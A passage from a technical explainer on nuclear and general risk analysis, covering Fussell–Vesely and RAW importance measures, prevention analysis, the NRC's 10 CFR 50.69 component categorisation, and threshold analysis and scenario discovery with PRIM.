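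The same division inflates RAW when the total risk is very low. Park and colleagues studied a Korean small modular reactor designed for a core damage frequency of about 1 in a billion per year. Two of its components, each with a failure probability of about 1 in 4 million, have a RAW of 296,005. Park and colleagues consider such scores misleading and favour an absolute test. The US developer NuScale, for example, treats a component as not significant if the core damage frequency would stay below 1 in a million per year with that component failed.

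However, that test wouldn't clear these two components. If the reactor's present risk is at its design target, losing either one would raise the core damage frequency to about 3 in 10,000 per year, about 300 times NuScale's limit. Of the 15 events with the highest FV, the test would clear four, all with a RAW of 45 or less. The other 11 have a high RAW both because the reactor really depends on them and because the baseline risk in the denominator is small.

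### Rankings change when the operator acts on them

A ranking describes the system as it is now. If the operator in the safeguard example follows the FV ranking and makes filter B ten times more reliable, the risk falls to 0.0015, and access control A, previously last, ranks first with an FV of 67%. If the operator instead neglected A because of its low FV, and A's failure probability rose to 0.01, the risk would be 0.015 and A's FV would again be 67%.

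Laitonen and Niemelä added a second pump and valve to their water line, then made the pipe ten times more reliable, and finally did the same for the new pump. Improving the pump cut the line's failure probability from 12 in a million to 3 in a million. It also raised the new valve's FV from about 8% to 33% and its RAW from about 830 to 3,300, although the valve itself had not changed. With cut-offs of 10% for FV and 1,000 for RAW, the valve would have moved from the low-risk category to the high-risk one.

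The analyst should recalculate the ranking after each planned change and judge the whole plan by comparing the total risk before and after it.

### What the model leaves out

A component or failure that is missing from the model in effect has an importance of zero. Leaving it out also distorts the other scores and can raise or lower the risk estimate. In the safeguard example, leaving out access control A would lower the estimate to 0.005 and raise B's FV from 83% to 100%. Leaving out B instead would make C's failure sufficient by itself in the model, and the estimate would rise to 0.101.

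Zhu proposed measuring an event's significance by how much the result changes when the analyst leaves the event out. One version applies to the present risk and another to the change in risk from a proposed alteration. The measure helps an analyst decide which events a simplified model can omit, but it applies only to events that someone has already identified.

Links between failures are easy to overlook. Youngblood, Blanchard and Diaconeasa (2024), in *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin*, consider a cut set that requires five failures after an initial disturbance. If one cause can produce all five, only that cause has to occur, so the cut set is more likely than it seems. They describe much of risk analysis as a search for such links. Cyberattacks make the search harder, because an attacker might cause failures that nobody would expect to occur by chance.

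Some omissions from a risk model are easier to fix. In *Risk-Informed Safety Margin Characterization Case Study*, Blanchard and Youngblood studied equipment inside a reactor's containment building. The plant's risk model left out most power cables and junction boxes, so they treated each one as part of the equipment that depends on it. Analysts could list everything outside the model and assign each item to a modelled component where possible. The list would also show reviewers which items have no score.

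### The exchange of 1998 and the advisory committee's letter

Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998), in *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications*, examined how importance measures are used to rank components and sort them into categories. They found that a component's importance has no simple relationship to the importance of a group that contains it, so some common measures don't realistically show how the overall risk responds when failure probabilities change. They also questioned how robust the conclusions drawn from these measures were, because the measures usually ignore uncertainty about those probabilities.

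William Vesely, who had helped develop both FV and RAW, replied in the same journal, and the three answered him in a single page, *Response to 'Supplemental viewpoints on the use of importance measures'* (1998). According to Laitonen and Niemelä, both sides held that FV and RAW have no direct relationship. Laitonen and Niemelä disagree, citing the formula that links the two through the component's failure probability. The positions are compatible, since FV alone doesn't determine RAW, but because of the formula, high scores on both measures are not two independent pieces of evidence.

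Vesely made a stronger criticism in *Reservations on "ASME Risk-Based Inservice Inspection and Testing"* (1998). The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) had used FV to categorise components for inspection and testing. Vesely objected that FV can miss important contributors and that relying on it could lead to "nonsafe" conclusions. For example, an FV ranking could miss access control A, which has a low FV but a high RAW. Vesely wanted analysts to combine importance measures with established safety and engineering principles.

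The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards took a similar view in a February 2000 letter to the agency's chairman. It wrote that the best basis for a decision is each option's effect on the frequency of core damage or of a large early release of radioactive material. Importance measures are for cases where that effect is hard to calculate, such as deciding which components need special quality and testing requirements.

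The committee gave three limitations. A group of components can matter even if no single component in it does. Incomplete treatment of fires, human performance or reactor shutdowns distorts the scores. Analysts choose the cut-offs between categories without knowing how these cut-offs relate to accident frequency. Plants used different cut-offs, and some gave more weight to RAW than to FV. Because any criterion would be partly arbitrary, the committee wanted the experts who make the final classification to see sensitivity analyses and the results of alternative methods. It also recommended an NRC project to identify each method's limitations and write guidance for those experts.

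### Choosing a set that prevents the accident

Some plants had stopped using importance measures for this purpose and adopted top event prevention analysis, which the committee thought might strengthen defence in depth. The method, which dates from 1988, looks for a set of components that is sufficient to prevent the accident if all of them work, rather than scoring components one by one. *Applying Risk Models to Formulation of Safety Cases* (Youngblood, 1998) presented it as an alternative to classifying components by importance, because those classifications were hard to interpret. *Risk significance and safety significance* (Youngblood, 2001) proposed a measure called prevention worth, which scores a component by the combinations of working components that prevent the accident, whereas FV uses the combinations of failures that cause it.

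A prevention set contains at least one event from every minimal cut set. The safeguard example has two smallest prevention sets, A with B and A with C, so the operator must look after A and can choose the cheaper of B and C. A level 2 set contains at least two events from every minimal cut set, so it still protects the system if one component fails. The example has no level 2 set because A is a cut set by itself. The software that Youngblood and colleagues used flags cut sets with too few events, showing engineers where the design lacks redundancy.

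Blanchard and Youngblood compared prevention analysis with importance measures on an air supply with three compressors and a nitrogen backup. The usual cut-offs for importance measures selected the nitrogen line and the air filters but none of the compressors, because each compressor has backups. Level 2 prevention analysis selected the nitrogen line, the air receivers and at least one compressor, so the protected equipment included a complete route for supplying air.

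Their main study asked which of about 50 groups of equipment inside the containment building must be able to withstand the harsh conditions after an accident. FV picked 13 groups, and the prevention set they chose covered 17. They then assumed that all the other groups would fail in those conditions:

| Equipment able to withstand the conditions | Core damage frequency per year |
|---|---|
| Original model, without these failures | 2.4 in 100,000 |
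| 13 groups chosen by FV | 18 in 100,000 |
| 17 groups chosen by prevention analysis | 2.5 in 100,000 |

The comparison is slightly uneven, because the second selection protects four more groups and Blanchard and Youngblood accept that a lower FV cut-off might have been necessary. They also calculated FV with every group assumed to fail, which raised the total risk and may have pushed some important groups below the cut-off.

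Prevention analysis requires a lot of computation. The air supply has few prevention sets, but the containment study produced more than 180,000, each with over 400 basic events. Youngblood and colleagues applied the method to large early releases in a plant model with nearly 150,000 cut sets, and estimated that there could be hundreds of millions of prevention sets. They couldn't find them all, and twice they had to stop and keep only the smaller sets found so far, so a better choice may have been among those they discarded. They also started from a prevention set for core damage and had used an importance measure to add components to it, so the method did not entirely replace such measures.

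Counting events also ignores how likely they are. If the operator in the safeguard example protected A and B and let C fail completely, the risk would be 0.051, five times the limit. Analysts can leave events with a high failure probability out of the count. They can also calculate the risk with everything outside the set failed, as Blanchard and Youngblood did. This calculation can also reveal cut sets that truncation removed, which the analyst can add before choosing the set again.

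## Importance measures in US nuclear regulation

Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulation 10 CFR 50.69, owners of US nuclear plants may treat some components much like ordinary industrial equipment instead of maintaining them to nuclear standards. A component's Fussell–Vesely importance (FV) and risk achievement worth (RAW) help determine whether it qualifies. The main cut-offs are an FV of 0.005 and a RAW of 2, but a component that scores below both must also pass several other tests.

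### Risk-informed decisions

The NRC measures a reactor's risk mainly by two frequencies. Core damage frequency (CDF) is the expected number of accidents per year that severely damage the reactor's fuel. Large early release frequency (LERF) covers only those accidents that also release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby can reach safety.

The NRC used probabilistic analyses as early as the late 1970s, and in 1995 adopted a policy of using them more widely. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) explains that the agency's decisions are risk-informed rather than risk-based, which means that the results of a risk model are one input and never the sole basis for a decision.

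Regulatory Guide 1.174 applies this policy to changes at existing plants. A change has to preserve safety margins and defence in depth (several layers of protection, so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them), and the owner has to monitor its effects. Under the guide, the NRC normally accepts an increase in CDF of less than 1 in a million per year, and will consider an increase of up to 10 in a million per year if the plant's total CDF is below 1 in 10,000 per year. The limits for LERF are ten times lower.

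### Four safety classes

US regulations originally classified equipment without using probabilities. Engineers listed the accidents that a plant must withstand, and called the equipment needed to withstand them "safety-related". Risk models later showed that some of this equipment hardly affects safety, while some equipment outside the category matters a great deal. Section 50.69, which the agency published in NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004), keeps the old division and adds a second one:

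| | Safety-related | Not safety-related |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-significant | RISC-1 | RISC-2 |
| Low safety significance | RISC-3 | RISC-4 |

RISC stands for "risk-informed safety class". Owners gain most from RISC-3, because it frees safety-related equipment from much of its "special treatment". NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.201, *Guidelines for Categorizing Structures, Systems, and Components in Nuclear Power Plants*, defines special treatment as requirements that give more assurance than normal industrial practice. According to the online text of the regulation, eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, the owner no longer has to apply the nuclear quality assurance programme or several testing and reporting rules to RISC-3 equipment. The equipment must still be able to do its job in the accidents it was designed for, and the owner must inspect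 and test it periodically.

The reclassification can also add work. The owner has to check that RISC-2 equipment is maintained well enough to perform as assumed in the risk model.

The scheme is voluntary, but an owner who adopts it needs an amendment to the plant's licence. The owner can choose which systems to classify, but must classify every component in a chosen system, because one component may serve several functions. The South Texas Project nuclear plant obtained a similar exemption before the rule existed, and the Surry plant in Virginia tried out a draft of the industry's procedure.

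### From a ranking to a class

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), known as NEI 00-04, sets out that procedure, and Regulatory Guide 1.201 endorses it. Analysts first list a system's functions and the components that each function needs. They then calculate FV and RAW for both CDF and LERF. A component is a candidate for the safety-significant classes if it exceeds any of three cut-offs:

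- an FV of 0.005, added up over all its basic events, including failures from a shared cause
- a RAW of 2 for any of its own basic events
- a RAW of 20 for any shared-cause event that includes it.

The guide gives the example of a valve, A, with two similar valves, B and C:

| Basic event | FV | RAW |
|---|---|---|
| A fails to open | 0.002 | 1.7 |
| A fails to remain closed | 0.00002 | 1.1 |
| A is closed for maintenance | 0.0035 | 1.7 |
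| A, B and C fail to open from a shared cause | 0.004 | 54 |
| A and B fail to open from a shared cause | 0.0007 | 5.6 |
| A and C fail to open from a shared cause | 0.0006 | 4.9 |

None of valve A's events has an FV above 0.005, but their FVs add up to 0.0108, so the valve qualifies. It also qualifies because the shared-cause event has a RAW of 54, and valves B and C qualify for the same reason.

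Analysts repeat the calculation separately for fires, earthquakes, other external hazards and reactor shutdowns, so that a cautious model of one hazard doesn't hide components that matter for another. They then average the scores, weighting each hazard by its share of the total risk. If a component matters only for a hazard that contributes 1% of the risk, and its FV for that hazard is 0.3, its combined FV is 0.003.

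A plant must have a risk model for accidents that start with internal failures, but it may use simpler screening methods for other hazards. If it does, all the equipment that the screening relies on counts as safety-significant. A fuller model could therefore release more equipment from special treatment. *Review of PRA in Regulated Power Reactor Applications* (Kee and Johnson, 2016) estimates that adding a fire model costs between $2.2 million and $6.3 million over five years. Maintaining a risk model costs a site with two reactors about $1 million a year. A related programme, which lets owners use the model to set their own testing intervals, saves such a site at most $250,000 a year, and only if the site can turn the avoided work into lower labour costs. An owner may therefore need several uses for the same model to justify its cost.

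Analysts then run sensitivity studies on the components below the importance cut-offs. They recalculate the rankings with every human error probability at its 95th percentile, then with every one at its 5th. They do the same for common-cause failure probabilities, then recalculate the rankings assuming that no equipment is out of service for maintenance. If a component exceeds a cut-off in any of these studies, the analysts report this to the expert panel that makes the final classification.

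**Defence in depth.** Safety-related components that still look unimportant face a test that doesn't use importance measures. Engineers assume that the component doesn't work, and neither do any identical backups in the same system that are also due for a low classification. They then check what protection remains. The more often an accident is likely to start, the more protection the guide requires:

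| How often the initial event occurs | Example | Protection that must remain |
|---|---|---|
| More than once in 10 years | Reactor trip | Three different trains, or two redundant systems |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | Relief valve stuck open | One train and one redundant system |
| Once in 100 to 1,000 years | Loss of one safety-related DC supply | Two different trains |
| Less than once in 1,000 years | Large loss of coolant | One redundant automatic system |

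A train is one complete line of equipment that can perform the required function. In the guide's example, a set of pumps that spray water onto the core at low pressure passes the test for a large loss of coolant because another automatic system, with at least two trains, can also supply the water. Further questions cover the containment building, such as whether the component isolates pipes that pass through the building's walls.

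To test all the relaxations at once, analysts next make every low-significance component in the model less reliable, for example by multiplying their failure probabilities by 3 to 5, and compare the increase in risk with the acceptance guidelines in Regulatory Guide 1.174. If the increase is too large, they may have to lower the FV cut-off, perhaps to 0.0025, and sort the components again.

The result depends on the multiplier. In the earlier version of the safeguard example with 100 minor checks, making all the checks three times less reliable raises the risk by 7%, and making them five times less reliable raises it by 20%. The relaxation passes at either multiplier, but a multiplier of about nine would raise the risk to the operator's limit.

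A panel of at least five people from the plant, with expertise that includes operations, engineering and risk modelling, reviews the results. It can decide by simple majority. The panel can always move a component to a higher class, but it can't move one down if the component was significant in the internal-events model or the defence-in-depth test. It has more discretion if the component was significant only in a sensitivity study or the model of another hazard.

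One significant component makes the whole function significant, so everything that supports the function initially goes into a safety-significant class. The owner can then argue for exceptions, such as a drain line too small to divert much water, but the panel must approve each one.

### Where the cut-offs come from

The Nuclear Energy Institute gives little justification for its limits of 0.005 for FV and 2 for RAW beyond saying that they follow values already accepted for similar uses. One of these is the maintenance rule, 10 CFR 50.65, which requires owners to monitor whether maintenance keeps equipment working well enough. The industry's guide to that rule uses a RAW of 2 and a risk reduction worth of 1.005, which is equivalent to an FV of 0.005. The Institute does explain its higher RAW limit of 20 for shared causes. Such an event disables two or more trains at once, so its RAW is higher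 than that of a single component.

Other combinations were in use before the rule. In its 2000 letter, the NRC's advisory committee cited a scheme that ranked a component high if its FV exceeded 0.005 *and* its RAW exceeded 2, or if either measure was very high (0.1 for FV or 100 for RAW). Valve A would not have qualified under this scheme, judged by its total FV and the RAW of its own failures. NEI 00-04 is more cautious because a component needs to exceed the threshold for only one of the two measures.

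The two cut-offs also cover different kinds of component. A component that fails once in about 200 demands reaches both together, according to the formula that links FV and RAW. More reliable components reach the RAW cut-off first, and less reliable ones reach the FV cut-off first. Using both therefore avoids the weakness that Vesely criticised in FV rankings in 1998.

A rough calculation supports these cut-offs for a typical plant. Suppose the CDF is 1 in 100,000 per year. A component just below the FV cut-off contributes about 5 in 100 million of that. If it became five times less reliable, the CDF would rise by about 2 in 10 million, well within the increase of 1 in a million that regulators normally accept under Regulatory Guide 1.174. If a component just below the RAW cut-off stayed broken all year, the CDF would rise by almost 1 in 100,000, which is the largest increase they would consider.

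This argument has two limits. The cut-offs are ratios, so at a plant with ten times the CDF they would allow increases ten times as large. The increases also add up. If 100 components just below the FV cut-off, all in separate cut sets, each became five times as likely to fail, the CDF would rise by 2 in 100,000, twice the largest increase that would normally be considered under the guide. The study that degrades all the low-significance components together is therefore essential.

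### The maintenance rule and the performance index

Under the maintenance rule, a high ranking mainly affects how closely the owner monitors equipment. A mistaken low ranking is less serious than under section 50.69, because it doesn't remove the nuclear quality assurance requirements. An owner who moves equipment to RISC-3 or RISC-4 under section 50.69 is exempt from most of the maintenance rule for that equipment, including monitoring, but must still assess the risk before taking equipment out of service.

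The Mitigating Systems Performance Index uses importance differently. It is part of the NRC's programme for grading plants' safety performance, and covers the main systems that respond to an accident, such as emergency power and cooling. In simplified form,

index = sum of [Birnbaum importance × (observed unreliability or unavailability − baseline)].

Each term estimates how much a component's recent performance has raised or lowered the CDF. Suppose an emergency generator has a Birnbaum importance of 1 in 10,000 per year and was unavailable 2% of the time instead of the expected 1%. The extra unavailability adds 0.0001 × 0.01, or 1 in a million per year, to the total. A total above 1 in a million per year moves the plant from the best grade, green, to white.

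Birnbaum importance suits this purpose because it converts a change in performance directly into a change in risk, whereas FV and RAW would first have to be multiplied by the plant's CDF. The index also has no cut-off between important and unimportant components, so a small error in a component's importance causes only a small error in the result, while under section 50.69 the same error can move the component into a different class.

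### Objections to the cut-offs

Critics distrust fixed cut-offs for numbers that depend so heavily on a model. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, some argued that risk models gave much lower frequencies for major accidents than the historical record, and had not predicted what happened there. Siu and colleagues report that NRC commissioner George Apostolakis considered the first criticism oversimplified and the second a misunderstanding of what such models do. But an importance ranking can be wrong even if the total risk estimate is about right, for example if the model overestimates the risk of one kind of accident and omits another.

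The advisory committee raised more specific objections to a draft of NEI 00-04 in 2002, and its members recalled them at a 2004 NRC meeting. The committee wanted explicit criteria for the panel and attention to releases late in an accident, which LERF leaves out. It also found that the draft didn't directly assess the degradation of materials. The 2005 guideline addresses the first two points by listing seven conditions for the panel to consider and by including a check on whether a component is the only means of keeping the containment building intact in the long term. It addresses degradation less well, relying on failure rates that already reflect known forms of damage and on later updates to catch new ones.

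The NRC responds to doubts about the model by saying that the rule doesn't rely on the model alone. Section 50.69 requires owners to maintain defence in depth and to review their classifications at least once every two refuelling outages. They must also watch for RISC-3 equipment whose unreliability approaches the level assumed in the risk calculation. NRC inspectors have a procedure for checking these programmes, *10 CFR 50.69 Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems, and Components* (2021).

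The defence-in-depth test is the stronger of these two safeguards, because an error in a component's failure probability can't change its result. However, it still partly depends on the model, because engineers use the model's assumptions about which combinations of equipment are enough to prevent core damage.

How well monitoring works depends on how many similar components there are. Suppose the operator in the safeguard example tests each of the 100 minor checks monthly. At their normal failure probability of 0.001, about 1.2 tests would fail each year, and an alarm set at four failures a year would go off by chance in about 3% of years. If all the checks became three times as likely to fail, the chance of an alarm in the first year would be 48%. It would be 85% if they became five times as likely to fail, and at ten times an alarm would be almost certain. But a single check that became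 ten times as likely to fail would fail a test only about once in eight years. Monitoring can therefore reveal a general decline but not the decline of one component that rarely fails, and less frequent testing would make both harder to detect.

Relaxing requirements for low-significance equipment could itself be a shared cause of failures. If an owner bought cheaper parts for RISC-3 valves in several systems, one bad batch could affect them all. The Nuclear Energy Institute considers it extremely unlikely that all the low-significance equipment would get worse together, because plant staff would notice the extra failures and correct the cause. According to the guideline, risk models normally leave out shared causes that cross from one system to another, because different designs and operating conditions are assumed to make them negligible. An owner who changes suppliers for several systems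 at once should check that assumption.

### Changes since May 2025

In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. As of 8 July 2026, the 2004 version of section 50.69 was still in force.

The NRC had proposed a much broader change a week earlier. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a 553-page proposal with 17 main measures, several of which would extend the use of risk models beyond section 50.69:

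- Owners could use CDF and LERF to show that a change to a plant is minor enough not to need the NRC's approval in advance.
- Applicants who meet certain conditions could choose a new quality assurance programme, with stricter requirements for equipment that matters more to safety and risk.
- New definitions would focus the accidents that a plant must be designed for on "credible, realistic risks".

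The second measure would apply an idea similar to section 50.69 from the start of a project, instead of removing requirements afterwards. The third could affect which equipment counts as safety-related. Applicants for new reactors can already use section 50.69 if they apply under either of the NRC's two older licensing systems, Parts 50 and 52. A newer system, Part 53, is designed to be risk-informed and to suit any type of reactor.

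These changes were still proposals in the autumn of 2026. In July, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the commissioners would review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reports that the agency completed its first major change to reactor regulations under the order in October. That change lets applicants for commercial reactors use evidence from demonstration reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War, but it doesn't concern the ranking of components.

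The NRC is also changing the role of the advisory committee that questioned the cut-offs. In November 2026 it announced a rule that will focus the committee's reviews on novel designs and other safety-significant issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The agency says this will preserve independent review while helping the NRC meet the order's licensing deadlines.

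## Finding the assumptions that flip a decision

Section 50.69 turns importance scores into a yes-or-no decision about each component. Many other risk models inform a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a regulator should step in or an operator should launch a service. An analyst can work backwards from such a decision. Threshold analysis, also known as break-even analysis, finds how far each input would have to move to change the decision. Scenario discovery finds combinations of inputs that would change it, even when people disagree about how likely those combinations are.

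### Break-even values

A threshold analysis has four steps:

1. State the decision rule, including the output it uses and the limit.
2. Run the model with every input at its base value to see which decision follows.
3. Move one input until the output equals the limit. This is the input's break-even or tipping value, a figure that analysts have also calculated for models of AI takeover.
4. Judge how plausible that value is.

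The third step takes a line of algebra if the model is a simple formula. For a simulation, the analyst can start with one value that keeps the decision and one that changes it, try the value halfway between them, and keep halving the gap.

Suppose the regulator in the misuse example lowers its limit from $500 million a year to $100 million, ten times the median. The model multiplies its inputs, so any one of them would have to rise tenfold to reach the limit if the others stayed at their medians:

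| Input | Median | Break-even value | Chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $500,000 | 6% |
| Actors | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Attempts per actor | 10 | 100 | 2 in a million |
| Success probability | 2% | 20% | 2 in a million |

Only the fourth step separates the inputs. A tornado chart would rank them in the same order, but the table also gives the regulator a specific claim to check, such as whether the average successful attack could cost $500,000.

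The rule must specify which summary of the output to compare with the limit. If the regulator used the mean annual harm of $65 million, raising the median damage from $50,000 to $77,000 would be enough to change the decision. Keeping the median at $50,000 but raising the log-standard deviation of damage from 1.5 to 1.76 would also change it, and few experts could tell those two values apart.

Break-even values are especially useful for assumptions that have no distribution. In the safeguard example, one such assumption is that filter B and monitor C fail independently, so C misses 10% of the requests that get past B. The design stays within the operator's limit of 1 in 100 until that share reaches 18%. A test could show whether the share is above 18%, and the operator doesn't need to know exactly how dependent the two failures are.

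### When moderate rises combine

Harm has a 12% chance of exceeding $100 million, but someone who read only the table might put it at about 6%, or 7% after adding the chances together. In about six out of ten draws above the limit, no input reaches its own break-even value.

Among the input combinations that produce exactly $100 million in harm, the most likely on the logarithmic scale has damage of $199,000, 1,850 actors, 11.7 attempts each and a success probability of 2.3%. Damage is at its 82nd percentile, the number of actors is at its 73rd, and the other two inputs are at their 62nd. None of these values would be surprising on its own, but together they raise harm tenfold.

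Single-input thresholds can't establish that a decision is safe. They show whether an input could change the decision on its own, which is enough when the dispute is about that input. If the inputs have distributions, the analyst should report the overall chance of crossing the limit beside the thresholds. Varying two inputs together also helps. When damage and actors vary and the other inputs stay at their medians, the estimate crosses the limit 10% of the time, so a chart of those two inputs would show most of the danger. With dozens of inputs, though, there are too many pairs to chart, and the combination that matters may involve three or four inputs.

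### Searching for combinations

Scenario discovery automates the search. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, developed it in the 2000s for decisions under deep uncertainty. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) uses "deep uncertainty" for cases where the key probabilities are unknown and people disagree about how the system works and which outcomes matter most. The analyst runs the model over many combinations of inputs, spread evenly over their ranges, and marks each run in which the policy fails. An algorithm then searches for a simple description of the failures, usually a "box" that sets a lower or upper limit on each of a few inputs.

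Three criteria describe how good a box is:

- Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box.
- Density is the share of runs inside the box that are failures.
- Interpretability is how easily people can understand and use the box. Analysts usually judge it by the number of inputs that the box restricts and the number of boxes.

The misuse example shows how they conflict. Suppose the analyst samples each input evenly on a logarithmic scale between its 5th and 95th percentiles. About 11% of runs exceed $100 million. Four possible boxes are:

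| Box | Inputs restricted | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage above $114,000, more than 1,000 actors | 2 | 82% | 57% |
| Damage above $172,000, more than 1,500 actors | 2 | 61% | 75% |
| Damage above $259,000, more than 2,300 actors | 2 | 33% | 90% |
| Damage above $114,000, more than 1,000 actors, more than 6.6 attempts each, success probability above 1.3% | 4 | 61% | 75% |

Shrinking the box raises its density and lowers its coverage. The last box scores the same as the second but takes twice as many conditions to describe, so the second is better. Bryant (2009) notes in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* that no all-purpose formula can combine the three criteria into one score. A regulator might choose the first box to get early warning, or the third to act only when failure is nearly certain.

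### The Patient Rule Induction Method

Most analysts use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM) to find boxes. Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published this three-stage method in 1999 for finding regions of a dataset where some variable is unusually high.

**Peeling** starts with a box that contains every run. For each numerical input, the algorithm tests removing a thin slice of runs, typically 5% or 10% of those left, from the bottom or top of the range. The original version removes the slice that leaves the highest density, then repeats the search on the smaller box. In the misuse example, removing the tenth of runs with the lowest damage discards no failures and raises the density from 11.5% to 12.7%. Removing the tenth with the fewest attempts would raise it only to 12.3%, because those runs include 4% of the failures. The method is called "patient" because the slices are thin,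 so one poor choice discards little data.

Peeling can cut too deep because each limit was set when the other limits were looser. In the pasting step, the algorithm therefore tries adding thin slices back to the box and keeps any that improve it.

Peeling produces a series of boxes, from large ones with high coverage to small ones with high density. The analyst plots coverage against density for these boxes and picks one.

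*Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) reports that small slices are usually better, but can lead the algorithm to trim the ends of a range that should have stayed whole. It also describes adding new model runs where the data are thinnest, which can improve the result.

Categorical inputs, such as a choice between two submodels, need a different rule for deciding what to cut. The algorithm can only remove a whole category, which may be a third of the data, and a cut that large often gives the biggest immediate gain in density. *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016) gives an example with 110 runs, 30 of them of interest. The original rule removes a category containing five of the 30, while a rule that divides the gain in density by the number of runs removed takes a thin slice off a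 numerical input instead. In a model of the European energy system with 46 inputs of mixed types, the second rule found boxes with better coverage and density. It made almost no difference when every input was numerical.

### A renewable energy target

Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert demonstrated the method in 2010 on a proposal that the United States get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They wanted to know under what conditions the policy would cost too much. Their dataset has 882 runs of an economic model with nine uncertain inputs, and costs were unacceptably high in 89 of the runs.

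EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats the search on the same data, with slightly different results from the original article's. Peeling ended at a box that restricted six inputs and contained 45 runs. All 45 were failures, but they made up only 51% of all the failures in the data. Following Bryant and Lempert, the analyst went back to an earlier box that restricted only four inputs. It contained 87 runs, of which 67 were failures (a density of 77%), and it captured 75% of all failures (its coverage).

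| Input | Range sampled | Range in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost biomass supply, million tons | 450 to 1,000 | 450 to 756 |
| Price of biomass beyond that supply, per ton | $90 to $200 | $150 to $200 |
| Elasticity of transport fuel demand | −0.8 to −0.2 | −0.42 to −0.2 |
| Biofuel production cost, per unit | $67 to $134 | $73 to $134 |

The last restriction excludes very little. In a rough significance test, a restriction with no real effect would look at least as useful about 16% of the time, so the analyst dropped the last restriction. The remaining three-input box has 76% coverage and 72% density. When the analyst repeated the search on ten resampled versions of the data, all three inputs appeared every time.

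The policy therefore tends to become too expensive when cheap biomass is scarce, additional biomass is costly and drivers barely cut back as fuel prices rise. Two of the nine uncertain inputs concern the oil market, and neither appears in the description. A planner could use the box to write an escape clause, such as one that relaxes the target if biomass passes $150 a ton.

But 21 of the 89 failures lie outside the box, and a search for a second box found nothing dense enough to be useful. A classification tree, the main alternative to PRIM, split the same runs into eight boxes. Together, the two boxes with the most failures had higher coverage (83%) but a density of only 57%.

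### Robust decision making

Scenario discovery is usually one step in robust decision making, a planning method that Lempert, Popper and Bankes of RAND set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003).

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to find a policy that performs acceptably across a very wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. Conventional analysis instead starts from a most likely future and looks for the policy that does best in it.

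The analyst starts with a candidate policy, tests it over many combinations of inputs and uses scenario discovery to find where it fails. The planners then look for changes that would fix those failures, and the analyst tests the revised policy on the same combinations and repeats the search. In the misuse example, a measure that halved the success probability would cut the share of runs above $100 million from 11% to 5%. The next search would cover only the remaining failures, and the planners would decide whether a further measure was worth its cost.

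Proposals to apply this approach to AI policy have begun to appear. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that governments draw up a broad set of AI crisis scenarios and list the capabilities each would require, as the US and UK governments already do for other emergencies. Because funding every capability would far exceed any realistic budget, the paper suggests favouring those that are valuable in many futures and those that protect cheaply against the most severe ones. It names robust decision making as one way to choose. Governments would revisit the choice whenever conditions they monitor reached signposts agreed in advance. The paper leaves open which model would supply the runs, but a quantitative search for failures would need one, along with a definition of failure that the planners accept.

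### Objections and replies

**Boxes fit diagonal boundaries badly.** A box's sides run parallel to the axes, but many models fail along a slope, where more of one input makes up for less of another. The misuse example is one of these models, so none of its boxes has both high coverage and high density. ter Horst and colleagues tested this on 10,000 points, with the failures concentrated in a rectangle tilted by 45 degrees. PRIM's single box had a coverage of 79% and a density of 80%. An algorithm that can draw sloping boundaries reached 80% and 84%, but it split the rectangle into two regions that were harder to describe. ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM is still the algorithm of choice, although they compared it with only one sloping-boundary algorithm, on two simple shapes.

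Analysts can often do better by combining inputs into a new one that has a clear meaning. In the misuse example, multiplying the number of actors by the damage per success gives the harm if every actor succeeded once. A single condition, that this harm exceeds $390 million, has a coverage of 78% and a density of 69%. A box with separate limits on actors and damage covers only about 68% of failures at the same density.

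**PRIM can miss the best box.** It takes the best step available at each point without reconsidering the whole sequence. Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, warn that such a search can get stuck on a box that no small change improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere. To address this, they combine the results of many searches on randomly varied versions of the data.

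**The results depend on the range and spacing of the samples.** If Bryant and Lempert had sampled biomass prices only up to $150 a ton, their dataset would have contained none of the runs in the box, and the policy would have looked much safer. In the misuse example, sampling damage evenly in dollars instead of on a logarithmic scale would raise the share of runs above $100 million from 11% to 31%, and the density of the first box from 57% to 66%. These percentages describe the sample, so readers should not treat them as probabilities. Sampling does not change the combinations of inputs at which the model crosses the limit. It is therefore best to start with wide ranges and check whether a box ends at the edge of a range only because the sampling stopped there.

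**Probabilities still matter.** A planner can't pay to prevent every failure, and a box alone doesn't show how likely its conditions are. Defenders of the method reply that it postpones the question of probability until people know which probabilities matter. Suppose a countermeasure costs $10 million a year and would prevent $100 million of harm a year if damage exceeded $114,000 and there were more than 1,000 actors, but would achieve nothing otherwise. It is worth buying if those conditions have more than a 10% chance of holding. Under the original distributions, the chance is 15%. Someone who thinks the median damage is $25,000 instead of $50,000 would put the chance at 8% and decline. People who disagree about the purchase can then discuss the typical damage from a successful attack and set aside inputs that don't affect the decision.

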